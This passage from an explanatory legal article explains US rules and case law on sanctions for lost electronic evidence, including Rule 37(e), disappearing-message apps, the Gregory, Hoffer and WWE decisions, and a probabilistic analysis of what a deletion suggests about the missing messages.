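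The affiliate was sanctioned even though the vendor's error was accidental and the affiliate did not delete the data itself. This fits the drafters' advice to ask how well a party protected against a known risk. Suppliers routinely delete customers' data, for example when a contract ends or a system changes, so a party that relies on a supplier should tell it about the hold in writing and get confirmation that deletion has stopped. Keeping a separate copy of important data is safer.

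### Disappearing messages

Messaging apps such as Signal can erase a conversation minutes or days after people read it. In January 2024 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced new standard wording to cover such apps. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations* says the new wording applied to the agencies' preservation letters, grand jury subpoenas and "second requests", which are detailed demands for information made during merger reviews. According to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Update Preservation Obligation Guidance*, the model second request now expressly covers "Messaging Applications" and "Collaborative Work Environments".

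The agencies presented this as a reminder of an existing duty. Manish Kumar, a senior antitrust official, said that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance", and that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. Many people use disappearing messages for privacy or security, so his description of the apps as "designed to hide evidence" is too sweeping, but a company under investigation has to preserve the messages whatever its reason for using the app.

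A company that receives a preservation notice may be unable to comply with it. McDermott's *FTC and DOJ* points out that some platforms may lack the means to preserve and extract data. Compliance may therefore depend on which apps the company let employees use long before the investigation, when it had no duty to preserve anything.

The Justice Department has since moved the 2024 announcement to its archive, which carries a general warning that its material may be outdated. Courts have continued to punish the loss of such messages. *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*, by Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander, reports that the Delaware court imposed sanctions in May 2026 over lost Signal messages in a suit about the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment.

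On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche gave federal prosecutors guidance on the records companies keep of their use of AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. They should also ask whether choices such as "zero data retention", under which an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs, were reasonable given the risks. The guidance creates no new legal obligation, but it gives companies a reason to think about their records before an investigation starts, because prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding how to treat the company.

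### The cost of keeping too much

A company that fears sanctions can protect itself by keeping almost everything. Gross (2015), in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions*, argued that the law before the 2015 reform encouraged this. Companies had to preserve records before anyone sued. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether merely negligent deletion could bring severe sanctions, so the safest course was to prepare for the strictest court. Much of the expense was wasted because many of the expected disputes never reached court.

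Even a modest hold covers a large number of messages. At the rate given in the federal judges' pocket guide, an employee sends or receives about 25,000 messages a year, so a five-year hold on 20 people covers 2.5 million. Storage is only part of the cost, because lawyers also have to pick out the relevant messages, work through duplicates, and decipher slang and abbreviations. Gross accepted that search and sorting software could cheaply avoid some of these problems, and such software has improved greatly since 2015.

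It is harder to say how much of this preservation is excessive, because a company can add up its storage and legal bills but cannot easily value the evidence that a narrower hold would have lost. Concern about cost was still a major reason for the 2015 reform, which reserved the harshest sanctions for parties that intended to deprive an opponent of electronic evidence.

Gross doubted that the reform would create a uniform standard, partly because states could keep their own rules. State rules still differ. The New York judge in the SKOUT case imposed sanctions for gross negligence. *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026) explains that Delaware's version of Rule 37(e) allows a court to presume that lost information was unfavourable if a party lost it recklessly. A company that could face suits in these courts still has reason to keep more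 than the federal rule requires.

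## Rule 37(e): conditions and remedies

When a party loses electronic evidence, a federal judge first checks whether the four conditions of Rule 37(e) are met. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the rule with its drafters' notes. If any condition fails, the judge cannot act under the rule. If all four hold, the available remedies depend on whether the loss harmed the other side and why it happened.

### The four conditions

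1. The party had a duty to preserve the information.
2. The party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. The information was lost because of that failure.
4. Nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery.

The common law determines whether there was a duty to preserve the data, and the quality of the litigation hold largely determines whether the steps taken were reasonable. The third condition is that the failure to take reasonable steps caused the loss, so a careless hold does not meet it if a good hold would also have failed to save the data.

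The fourth condition ends many disputes because electronic records often exist in several places. The drafters told judges to look for a substitute first, with effort proportionate to the importance of the evidence. The party complaining of the loss has to look too. *Dealing with Prejudice* (Allman, 2020), a survey of cases by a former general counsel who helped propose the new rule, describes a Kansas suit over a missing video. The court refused any remedy because the complaining party had never subpoenaed a third party that held a copy.

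Courts disagree about whether testimony can replace a lost record. An Illinois court decided that a chance to cross-examine witnesses about missing text messages was not enough, while a North Carolina court thought depositions could sometimes be enough. The Illinois view is more convincing for messages, because they would often embarrass the people who remember them.

### What each branch allows

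Under Rule 37(e)(1), a judge who finds prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's ability to present its case, may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge may do so regardless of why the party lost the information. Because nobody can read the missing records to see how much they mattered, the rule leaves judges to decide which side must prove prejudice. Allman (2021), in *Informing Juries About Spoliation of Electronic Evidence After Amended Rule 37(e)*, cites a New Jersey decision that required "plausible, concrete suggestions" about what the lost evidence might have been.

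Rule 37(e)(2) applies only if the party intended to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation. The judge need not separately find prejudice, because a party that destroys evidence for this purpose probably expected it to help the opponent. The judge may then impose the severe sanctions but is never required to. The drafters advised against them where the information was relatively unimportant or a milder measure would repair the harm.

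| Measure | Prejudice without intent, (e)(1) | Intent to deprive, (e)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the other side's costs | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Excluding a specific item of evidence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Letting the parties tell the jury about the loss | Allowed | Allowed |
| Telling the jury it may consider the loss with all the other evidence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Barring all evidence on a party's central or only claim or defence | Forbidden | Allowed |
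| Adverse inference, permissive or mandatory | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Dismissal or default judgment | Forbidden | Allowed |

A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant without a trial on the merits. The entry on costs is "usually" because the rule does not mention costs. Most courts award them anyway, but *Amended Rule 37(e)* notes that an Indiana court refused for that reason.

The hardest line to draw is between two jury instructions. In one, the judge tells jurors that some messages are missing and that they may weigh that fact with the rest of the evidence. In the other, the judge tells them they may conclude from the loss itself that the messages were unfavourable to the party responsible. Jurors may not notice much difference, but only the second instruction requires a finding of intent.

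The rule also does not affect the traditional instruction about evidence that a party still has but chooses not to present at trial. That instruction requires no finding of intent to deprive. A modern judge might treat the goldsmith's jewel in *Armory* as withheld evidence of this kind.

### One set of chats, three outcomes

Suppose Alder, a coffee roaster, says that Brook, a supermarket chain, promised by phone in February to stock Alder's coffee for three years. On 1 March Alder's lawyer threatens to sue. Brook's chat software erases messages after 30 days. Brook's legal department asks for the deletion to stop but sends the request to the wrong address, and by the end of March the software has erased all of the buyers' February chats.

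In the first version, Brook's IT staff find a backup made on 1 March and recover every chat. Brook had a duty and handled it carelessly, but the fourth condition isn't met because the chats were recovered. The judge can make Brook pay for the recovery but can't order anything more under Rule 37(e).

If there were no backup, all four conditions would hold and the judge would turn to prejudice. Alder could probably establish it by showing that two buyers exchanged a dozen chats in the hour after the call and that no surviving email discusses the call. The judge could then let Alder tell the jury about the deletion and could stop the buyers from testifying that the chats never mentioned a promise. In *Cahill v. Dart* (2016), an Illinois court similarly barred testimony about what a missing stretch of video had shown. But the judge could not tell the jury to infer that the chats confirmed the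 promise. If Brook's emails had recorded the whole deal, Alder would have suffered no real prejudice and would get no remedy.

The third version differs only in the reason for the loss. The request reaches the right person, but a Brook director cancels it, writing that Alder must never see those chats. The judge can now instruct the jury that it must presume the chats were unfavourable to Brook, or enter judgment for Alder without a trial. The instruction is more likely, because courts generally consider milder sanctions before ending a case.

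Alder is missing the same chats in the second and third versions, and they may have been equally damaging to Brook in both. The outcomes differ because the director's order is evidence of what the chats contained, but a misaddressed email is not.

### How negligence stopped being enough

Before 2015, Brook might have faced an adverse inference in the second version too. Federal judges sanctioned the loss of evidence mainly under their inherent authority, which does not depend on any statute or rule. The appeals courts disagreed about how blameworthy a party had to be. *Rule 37(e)* lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and sometimes the D.C. Circuit, as courts that accepted negligence as enough. Others required bad faith. The Tenth Circuit reasoned in 1997 that carelessly losing a record does not show that a party thinks its case is weak.

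The best-known decision on the negligence side was *Residential Funding Corp. v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (2002), in which two companies sued each other for breach of contract. Residential Funding had agreed to produce its emails but had difficulty retrieving them from backup tapes, as *Court has Broad Discretion to Fashion Sanctions for Breach of Discovery Obligations* recounts. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the company failed to produce some of them in time for trial. DeGeorge asked for an adverse inference instruction, and the trial judge refused.

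The Second Circuit held that negligence could be enough for an adverse inference, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". This reasoning is close to Breyer's policy reason for the inference, and it does not depend on carelessness being a sign of what the evidence contained.

Scheindlin relied on *Residential Funding* when she told the jury in Laura Zubulake's case that it could hold missing evidence against UBS. The jury awarded about $9 million in compensation and more than $20 million in punitive damages, and according to Allman, Scheindlin later said she had no doubt the instruction was largely responsible.

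Such instructions were rare even under this standard. In *Sekisui American Corp. v. Hart* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), Scheindlin wrote that she had given one for lost electronic evidence in only three of roughly 4,000 civil cases. Most of those cases probably involved no lost evidence, so the figure does not show how a party fared once a judge found spoliation. It does suggest that companies were spending heavily to avoid an unlikely event, though one large verdict could justify much caution.

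In 2006, the rule makers had already tried to protect ordinary deletion. Unless circumstances were exceptional, the version of Rule 37(e) adopted that year barred sanctions "under these rules" for information lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of an electronic system. But judges could still impose sanctions under their inherent authority. Courts also held that deleting relevant evidence was never in good faith once the duty to preserve had begun, so parties lost the protection when they most needed it.

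In August 2013 the advisory committee published a draft that would have reserved sanctions mainly for wilful or bad-faith losses that caused substantial prejudice. The draft made an exception for a loss that "irreparably deprived" a party of a meaningful opportunity to present its case. The committee included this exception to preserve the approach of *Silvestri*, the case of the repaired car.

The committee received several thousand comments on its whole package of amendments, and many people who commented on the draft of Rule 37(e) found its standard confusing. In April 2014 the committee adopted the version now in force, which has no such exception and makes intent to deprive the sole test for severe sanctions. A court therefore cannot dismiss a party's case under the rule for carelessly losing a decisive database, although some courts can still dismiss a case over the careless loss of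 decisive physical evidence, such as a car.

The drafters expressly rejected *Residential Funding*. They reasoned that information lost through carelessness might have favoured either side, so presuming it was unfavourable to the party that lost it could affect the trial in a way the evidence never would have. This argument is sound as a matter of proof but weaker as an answer to the policy reason, because the innocent party now bears much of the risk of the other side's negligence.

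### *Gregory* and *Hoffer*

Some judges kept ruling as they had before the amendment. By early 2017, *Amended Rule 37(e)* had found about 100 district court opinions that applied or mentioned the new rule, and more than 60 decisions that ignored it. The Arizona federal court's *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022) cites several later examples, including a 2018 ruling that ordered adverse inference instructions under the negligence standard that the new rule had rejected. Boehning and Toal (2024) observe that many courts followed the rule strictly while others continued to rely on inherent authority.

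The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, addressed this problem in *Carrie Gregory v. State of Montana* (Collins, 2024). On 15 May 2020, Gregory was present when officers arrested her son in a car park outside a probation office in Great Falls. She said a probation officer, Tomeka Williams, violently twisted her arm without provocation and fractured her elbow. Williams said she pushed Gregory back because Gregory kept approaching the arrest. A surveillance camera recorded the whole encounter.

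Gregory's lawyer asked for the footage four days later. The official responsible, Wayne Bye, assumed that the system kept recordings for 30 days, but it kept them for 17. He and a colleague first tried to copy the footage to a CD, but the power cord for the CD burner was missing. They filmed the screen with a phone instead, and the lawyer found the result too poor to make out what had happened. Bye bought a new cord, but the files were too large for a CD. By the time the two men tried flash drives in early June, the system had erased the original.

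The trial judge found that the state had been reckless, but not grossly negligent or wilful. Relying on the court's inherent authority, he told the jury that Williams had used excessive force as a matter of law. The jury had to decide only what harm the force had caused and how much Gregory should receive. It awarded her $75,000.

Judge Collins and his colleagues reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on that claim. They found that all four conditions of Rule 37(e) were met. The state knew it had to keep the footage, failed to check how long the system stored it, and acted too slowly, and a poor copy could not replace what was lost. The rule therefore governed the loss, and a judge could not use inherent authority to avoid its limits. The instruction on excessive force was a more extreme form of adverse inference, so it required intent to deprive, and recklessness was not enough.

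The decision also narrows the curative measures available under (e)(1). In 2015 *Rule 37(e)* listed an order taking certain facts as established among the measures a judge could impose without finding intent. After *Gregory*, a judge in the Ninth Circuit cannot issue such an order on the ultimate fact in dispute without finding intent. An order about a minor fact may still be permissible if it goes no further than curing the prejudice.

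In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit settled its position on *Residential Funding*. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, alleging that they used excessive force during his arrest. An officer testified that he had used his taser twice and that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". The trial judge refused to give an adverse inference instruction because he saw insufficient evidence of intent and doubted the video had ever existed. The jury found for the officers.

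On appeal, Hoffer pointed out that the Second Circuit had continued to cite the old *Residential Funding* standard after 2015. The judges acknowledged this but held that the severe sanctions require a party to have acted in order to keep the evidence from its opponent. Negligence is not enough, and neither is knowing destruction without that intent. *Residential Funding* still applies to paper and physical objects.

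The Second Circuit also held that intent to deprive need only be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not. Some trial judges had required "clear and convincing" evidence because the sanctions are so severe. Preponderance is the usual standard in civil cases, and the drafters had not asked for a higher one. Intent is also already hard to prove, since it often depends on circumstantial evidence. The judge may decide whether there was intent or leave that to the jury. Under these standards, the court upheld the refusal to give the instruction Hoffer had requested.

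### Careless parties and failed destroyers

The rule can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. Gregory's lawyer asked for the video promptly, followed up in writing and suggested making a phone copy. She still lost the judgment she had won, because the officials who let the footage expire had been reckless rather than dishonest. At a new trial she could ask for curative measures, but these might not make up for the loss of a recording of the whole event.

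A party that wants evidence to disappear may also benefit from making the loss look like an oversight, for example by leaving auto-deletion on and writing nothing about it. Whether a court can tell the difference depends on how it infers intent from circumstances.

A stranger problem is that Rule 37(e) provides no sanction when a party tries to destroy evidence and fails, because nothing is lost. In a combination of the first and third versions of the Brook case, for example, the director deliberately lets the chats expire but a backup survives. The paper *Rule 37(e)* calls such a person the "intentional but incompetent spoliator".

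A judge would still have other powers. If Brook had violated a discovery order or given a false response to a request for documents, separate rules would allow sanctions. A federal statute allows sanctions against lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings, and a judge's inherent authority covers bad-faith conduct in litigation. But according to the article, these powers would presumably not permit an adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment for the attempt to destroy electronic evidence. If the director had tried and failed to shred printouts of the same chats, a judge could impose any of those sanctions. It is difficult to defend treating the two attempts differently because one involved paper and the other electronic files.

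A New York magistrate judge found a way around this in *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a trademark case. The plaintiffs had altered the addresses in emails they relied on to show that the defendants knew about their brand. They argued that nothing was lost because the original versions had turned up. *Magistrate Judge Applies Newly Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that the judge disagreed. He reasoned that the conflicting versions cast doubt on each other, so the originals were not an adequate replacement. He added that he could use his inherent authority even if the rule did not apply. According to CloudNine's *Alteration of Domain in Produced Emails Leads to Sanctions for Plaintiffs*, he barred the plaintiffs from relying on their versions and made them pay the defendants' costs of exposing the alteration.

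The reasoning works for forged emails but not for Brook's chats, because a complete backup leaves only one version of them. Courts may still be able to fall back on inherent authority after *Gregory*, since Collins held that the rule displaces that authority for losses the rule covers, and recovered chats are not lost. No decision described here settles whether a judge could go as far as ordering an adverse inference. Brook's jury might still hear about the director's order as ordinary evidence that the company feared what the chats contained.

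### What juries still hear

Some commentators called the 2015 rule the "end of sanctions". A report by Logikcull, a company that sells discovery software, estimated that litigants were more than a third less likely to face spoliation sanctions than in 2014. A 2019 review that Allman cites found that courts had denied severe sanctions in whole or in part in about 82 per cent of cases.

In reply, Allman argues that courts have changed remedies rather than abandoned them. His appendix lists cases in which courts used (e)(1) to let juries learn about lost electronic evidence, and he counts at least fifty by mid-2019. In *Nuvasive v. Madsen Medical* (2016), for instance, a California judge withdrew a planned adverse inference instruction because there was no finding of intent, but allowed both sides to present evidence about the loss.

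This remedy can matter a great deal. In a dispute between the printing company EPAC and a publisher, the judge told jurors that potentially important data was missing and that they could give this fact whatever weight they thought appropriate. EPAC won, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the instruction in 2020. A Colorado judge hearing a case against the singer Taylor Swift predicted that jurors would draw their own adverse inferences whether or not he told them to.

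If he was right, the old negligence standard may partly survive in practice, which Allman regards as a real risk. Judges disagree about how to limit this risk. An Oregon court planned to let lawyers argue for adverse inferences that the judge could not suggest, while an Alaska court planned to forbid such arguments. Other judges let the jury decide whether the destruction was intentional. The Northern District of California did so for destroyed emails in *DISH Network LLC v. Jadoo TV Inc* (2023), even though it had found negligence or gross negligence and no intentional spoliation.

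The fifty cases refute the claim that careless parties now escape all consequences, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do escape. The list includes cases in which a judge only planned to inform the jury, and it does not show how many similar requests other judges refused. Civil jury trials are also rare in federal court, so for most parties the prospect of a jury hearing about their missing records matters mainly as pressure to settle.

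## How courts find intent and what missing evidence can prove

Few people put in writing that they are deleting messages to keep them from an opponent, so courts usually infer intent to deprive from circumstances. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, lists several that can be relevant: the timing and method of the loss, why some evidence survived, and the party's own record-keeping policies. The inference becomes much stronger if the party also has no credible explanation.

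Proving intent under the rule requires showing why someone deleted a file, not just that they did it deliberately. In *Ayers v. Heritage-Crystal Clean* (2022), an Illinois judge believed that Ayers had deleted electronic evidence on purpose, but not to keep it from the other side. People wipe phones before selling them and delete messages that embarrass them, and some do so during a lawsuit without thinking about it.

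### Proof without a confession

Timing is often the easiest circumstance to establish, since devices tend to record when settings change or files are deleted. In the Delaware case described in *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies*, people deleted relevant messages on a "vast scale" around the time the other side served its discovery requests, and again around the time it asked the court to order them to comply. Because the timing matched twice, the deletions are hard to explain as coincidence or routine cleanup.

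Selective deletion suggests that someone looked at the material and chose what to remove. A person who needs storage space will usually delete the largest files, not the conversations with one colleague. What survives can be equally revealing, like the one backup tape that Rambus kept. The court found intent to deprive in *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, where an executive deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same, and the company then declined to pay an expert a nominal fee to assess the full loss.

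A departure from normal practice can also be evidence of intent. If a company has for years erased chats after 90 days, doing so again last month reveals little about its motives. But if it cuts the period to one day in the week it receives a letter threatening a lawsuit, the letter is an obvious possible explanation. Moving a conversation to a new app is weaker evidence, because people change apps for many reasons.

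A false statement about a loss suggests that the speaker had something to hide, but it is weaker evidence of the purpose behind the deletion, because an employee may lie to a boss or a judge to conceal carelessness. Courts can also treat the lie as a separate wrong. In the Delaware case, where some of those involved had also forged documents, the court made them pay legal fees as a penalty, in addition to drawing adverse inferences.

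Failure to use an available setting is the most disputed kind of proof, because it can result from either forgetfulness or dishonesty. In *Skanska USA Civil Southeast v. Bagelheads* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of bad faith against a construction company that made no effort to preserve mobile phone data until at least seven months after its litigation hold. The court saw "no cogent explanation, apart from bad faith" for the company's failure. In *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion* (2023), by contrast, a Maryland judge refused to find intent because inattention was "just as likely" to explain someone's approval of a deletion.

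Some trial courts have gone further. *WPE's Motion for Sanctions for Defendants' Spoliation of Evidence* (2026), filed by WP Engine in a dispute between two web companies, quotes a 2020 California ruling that a court may infer intent when a party knows documents may be relevant and fails to take measures to preserve them. If that were always enough, courts could find intent based on little more than recklessness, which *Gregory* and *Hoffer* do not allow. An unused setting should be treated as strong evidence of intent only when something makes forgetfulness unlikely, such as repeated warnings about that setting.

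It can also be unclear whose intent matters in a large organisation. A Utah court attributed intent to Target because the company had not properly instructed the employees who failed to keep the records. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017), a New York court inferred intent from the "stunningly derelict" conduct of several employees. These decisions are open to question, since many employees can be careless without any of them meaning to hide something. The better argument for them is that so many failures, all affecting the same important evidence, are unlikely to be accidental.

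When intent is a close question, some judges leave it to the jury. In *Hollis v. CEVA Logistics* (2022), the judge told jurors that they could presume a missing video was unfavourable to the company only if they decided that its purpose in failing to keep the video was to stop Hollis from using it. The evidence scholar Dale Nance argued that judges are better at assessing excuses because they hear so many, but Allman considers jurors just as competent. Leaving intent to the jury makes most sense when the motive for the deletion overlaps with the main dispute, because the jurors then have to judge the same witnesses anyway.

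### How far a deletion moves the odds

Proof of intent justifies an adverse inference because it is evidence of what the lost messages contained. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of a deletion if the message was unfavourable to its owner, divided by the probability of the same deletion if the message was favourable. Multiplying the odds that the message was unfavourable, as estimated before considering the deletion, by this ratio gives the odds after considering it.

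Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive has 100 unfavourable messages and 100 favourable ones, and deletes by hand 60 per cent of the unfavourable messages but only 10 per cent of the favourable ones. Of the 70 deleted messages, 60 were unfavourable. The likelihood ratio is 60 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 6. The odds that any one deleted message was unfavourable therefore rise from even to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

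If a program instead erases 95 per cent of both kinds, it removes 95 unfavourable messages and 95 favourable ones, so the ratio is 1 and the odds remain even. Far more evidence is lost than in the first case, but the loss does not indicate what any message contained.

The starting odds that a message was unfavourable matter as much as the ratio. If only 20 of the executive's 200 messages were unfavourable, an executive with the same habits would delete 12 unfavourable messages and 18 favourable ones. A deleted message would have only a 40 per cent chance of being unfavourable, even though the executive was plainly targeting unfavourable messages. A court therefore needs other evidence about what the messages were likely to contain. In Breyer's money order case, for example, there was already evidence that the missing money had reached the fund.

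Selective deletion also distorts what is left. In the first version of the example, 40 unfavourable and 90 favourable messages survive, so a lawyer who reads all of them will find that only 31 per cent hurt the executive, although half of the original messages did. When a party points to the thousands of harmless documents it produced, the deletion may explain why they make up so much of what survives.

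The calculation for the program leaves out the human decision to keep it running once a lawsuit is foreseeable. To weigh that decision, a court has to compare companies instead of messages. Suppose that 30 per cent of companies that fear what their messages would show leave the program on, and that 15 per cent of companies with nothing to fear do so by mistake. Companies in the first group are twice as likely to leave it on, so if a court starts with a 50 per cent probability that a company feared its messages, learning that the company left the program on raises that probability to 67 per cent.

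Innocent mistakes should be rarer if the company has an experienced legal department that has received written reminders about the setting. If the rate of such mistakes is 3 per cent instead of 15, the ratio is 10 and the probability is 91 per cent. The strength of the inference depends mostly on how common the innocent explanation is among similar companies, which courts can only estimate. The inference is also indirect, because it concerns what the company believed about its messages as a whole, and the company may have been wrong about them or worried about a different dispute. The recent antitrust cases against Google depended partly on this kind of decision.

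Multiplying together a separate likelihood ratio for every suspicious circumstance exaggerates their combined weight when the circumstances share a cause. For example, an executive who panics on receiving a subpoena may pick out the worst messages, delete them that evening and lie about it the next day. The selection, the timing and the lie all result from the same panic, so they are not independent proof.

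### The case for making the careless party bear the loss

By this reasoning, a careless loss of evidence should rarely lead to an adverse inference. Allman defends the intent requirement on this ground. He cites a 1935 article by John Maguire and Robert Vincent, who thought the inference depends on a sign that the party believed its case was weak.

The rival view, which the Second Circuit took in *Residential Funding*, is that the careless party should bear the risk whatever the evidence contained. Another invented example shows a reason for this view besides punishment. Take 100 lawsuits in which the defendant carelessly lost the one record that would have settled the case. Suppose the record would have favoured the plaintiff in half of them. If courts presume that the record favoured the plaintiff, they will wrongly decide the 50 cases in which it would have helped the defendant. If they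 presume nothing, the plaintiffs will lose for lack of proof and the courts will wrongly decide the other 50, so plaintiffs rather than careless defendants will bear the same number of errors.

Both policies produce the same number of errors. The drafters of Rule 37(e) were right that lost information might have favoured either side, but that alone does not determine who should suffer from the uncertainty. The plaintiffs in the example did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the loss, while the defendants could have, often by changing a setting.

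The best reply to this argument is that few lost records would have settled a case, and a rule that treated every careless loss as potentially decisive would push companies back towards the expense of saving everything. Courts can also relieve some of the harm through curative measures, without presuming anything about what the lost records contained. This reply is persuasive for marginal records in large cases. It is much weaker for the only video of a disputed arrest, which costs little to save and which no curative measure can replace.

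Nance argues that suppressing evidence creates new evidence, which serves as "a form of compensation" for what the missing evidence would have shown. A court can apply the same idea by changing who must prove a particular fact, without claiming to know what a missing message said.

### Cases that ended in severe sanctions

In the clearest federal cases, several kinds of circumstantial evidence support a finding of intent. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a developer of self-driving cars accused two former employees, one of them its former chief executive, and a rival company, AllRide, of stealing trade secrets. AllRide kept running a program that erased emails after 90 days, even after the court ordered it to preserve evidence. It also deleted email accounts and moved internal conversations to a service with disappearing messages. The California federal court imposed terminating sanctions,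 which decide a case against a party without a trial on the merits.

The auto-deletion alone might have been an oversight, but AllRide could not plausibly say the same of the deleted accounts or the switch to disappearing messages after a court order. Those acts also made it harder to believe that the company had forgotten about the 90-day setting.

The timeline in *FTC v. Noland* (2021) was shorter and stronger evidence of intent. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating James Noland's business as a suspected pyramid scheme. Noland learned of the investigation in May 2019, and by the next day he was moving his colleagues to Signal, where they used auto-deletion. Early in 2020, shortly before Noland and his co-defendants had to hand over their phones for copying, they deleted the app. An Arizona federal judge found intent to deprive and granted the agency an adverse inference, but the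 agency still had to prove the rest of its case.

Courts still make such findings. Bloomberg Law's *Court Sanctions Envestnet for Deleted Data in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Delaware found that Envestnet, a financial technology company, had acted with intent when it destroyed "highly relevant" evidence. Its opponent, FinApps, had accused Envestnet of stealing its trade secrets to build a copycat product. The judge let FinApps tell the jury about the loss and let the jury presume that the evidence was unfavourable to Envestnet.

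### The wrestling executives' Signal chats

Delaware's state courts can draw an adverse inference from recklessness, so a judge there need not decide whether a party destroyed evidence on purpose. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) relied on this lower standard in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*.

Vince McMahon, who controlled World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE), faced allegations of sexual misconduct and of paying to conceal it. He resigned in July 2022 and forced his way back in January 2023. That April, he agreed to combine WWE with a business owned by Endeavor, whose chief executive, Ari Emanuel, had been his friend for more than twenty years. Shareholders sued, alleging that McMahon had steered the sale to Emanuel in return for a senior job and help with a federal investigation.

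WWE had sent McMahon and his colleagues a hold notice about the misconduct allegations on 21 June 2022, telling them to turn off any automatic deletion. Signal keeps messages indefinitely unless a user changes the setting, and any participant can change it for everyone in a chat. The executives repeatedly changed the setting over the next seven months.

| Date | What was happening | Change to Signal chats |
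|---|---|---|
| 4–5 August 2022 | The Justice Department asks WWE for information about McMahon (5 August) | His chief of staff, then WWE's president, Nick Khan, each set a chat with him to delete after one hour |
| 10 August 2022 | McMahon, his daughter Stephanie and Khan discuss a deal with Emanuel over lunch | Stephanie sets a chat with her father to one hour |
| 21 November 2022 | McMahon speaks to a banker and seeks a draft letter offering to repay WWE's investigation costs | Khan changes a chat with McMahon several times, ending at one hour |
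| 3 January 2023 | The board again opposes McMahon's return, and he calls Emanuel three times | Khan sets a chat with McMahon to three hours |
| 13 January 2023 | WWE hires Emanuel's longtime banker as an adviser | McMahon sets two chats, one of them with Khan, to one day |

The pattern is suggestive, though less exact than it looks. The chief of staff's first change came a day before the government's request, and so many important events happened in this period that almost any date would fall near one. The stronger evidence is that people under a written duty to stop automatic deletion repeatedly turned it on by hand.

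The executives made matters worse by testifying that they were unfamiliar with Signal's retention settings. Laster did not believe them because they had changed those settings so often. Khan had once written the app's name backwards, as "Langis", and testified that he had no idea why.

The defendants also argued that a few lost messages could hardly matter in a case where two companies alone had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody could know how many messages the chats had contained, and that people who delete selectively are likely to have deleted the most sensitive ones. The example of the surviving archive shows the same distortion. McMahon also pointed out that he and Emanuel had discussed the deal openly in meetings and voicemails. Laster thought this made candid Signal messages more likely, which is a less convincing answer. The open discussions do show that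 the men were talking about the deal, but they also suggest that the men were not always trying to hide it.

The defendants wanted Laster to wait until trial, so he could judge their credibility before deciding what they had intended. He refused, because the setting changes were undisputed and recklessness was enough. He found that the executives had been reckless "at a minimum". The same facts could probably have supported the finding of intent that a federal judge would have needed.

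He then presumed five facts, which were only some of those the shareholders had requested:

- Emanuel's promise of a continuing role influenced McMahon's decisions about the merger.
- Emanuel's offer of indemnification and legal support influenced them too.
- McMahon decided to pursue a deal with Endeavor in 2022, before WWE began its official review of its options.
- Khan communicated with Emanuel between August and December 2022 to help bring the deal about.
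- McMahon and Khan worked with the bank to steer the process towards Endeavor and away from other bidders.

The defendants could still try to disprove these facts at trial, but they would need clear and convincing evidence instead of the usual preponderance. Laster reasoned that the people who had created the gap in the evidence should bear the burden. The presumptions covered only the conduct of McMahon and Khan, so he did not assume that other defendants knew of it or took part. He also declined to follow a 2010 Delaware ruling under which a spoliator could not win any important factual issue on his own word alone.

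The presumptions stay close to what other evidence already suggested. For instance, Emanuel's voicemails recorded his offer to help with the investigation, but the shareholders lacked proof that the offer had affected McMahon's decisions. *WWE Sanctions Ruling Pins Down Spoliation Lesson*, by Weingarten, a practising lawyer, suggests that the ruling may be the most carefully calibrated spoliation decision in recent memory. The ruling's practical effect is unknown. Bloomberg Law's *WWE Merger Trial Taken Off Calendar, Sparing McMahon for Now* (2026) reports that the trial due to begin on 8 June came off the court's calendar, with no reason immediately available.

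### When nobody can show what disappeared

WP Engine, which hosts websites built with the WordPress software, is suing Automattic and its chief executive, Matthew Mullenweg, in a California federal court. It says they demanded tens of millions of dollars and attacked its business when it refused to pay. On 21 September 2024, as the dispute became public, Mullenweg invited people to send him information from inside companies and suggested they use "Signal with disappearing messages". Two months earlier, his side had drafted a letter threatening WP Engine, so his side's duty to preserve evidence had probably begun before he made that suggestion.

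According to WP Engine, Automattic's lawyers wrote in April 2025 that Mullenweg had not activated auto-deletion on any messaging app. In October they told the court that his relevant messages on Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp "have been preserved". By April 2026 he had produced 16 Telegram messages, one Signal exchange and nothing from WhatsApp. Eslinger (2026), in *WordPress Judge Calls Deleted Message Claims 'Concerning'*, reports that a magistrate judge found it plausible that he had deleted relevant documents or let them disappear, and ordered sworn explanations.

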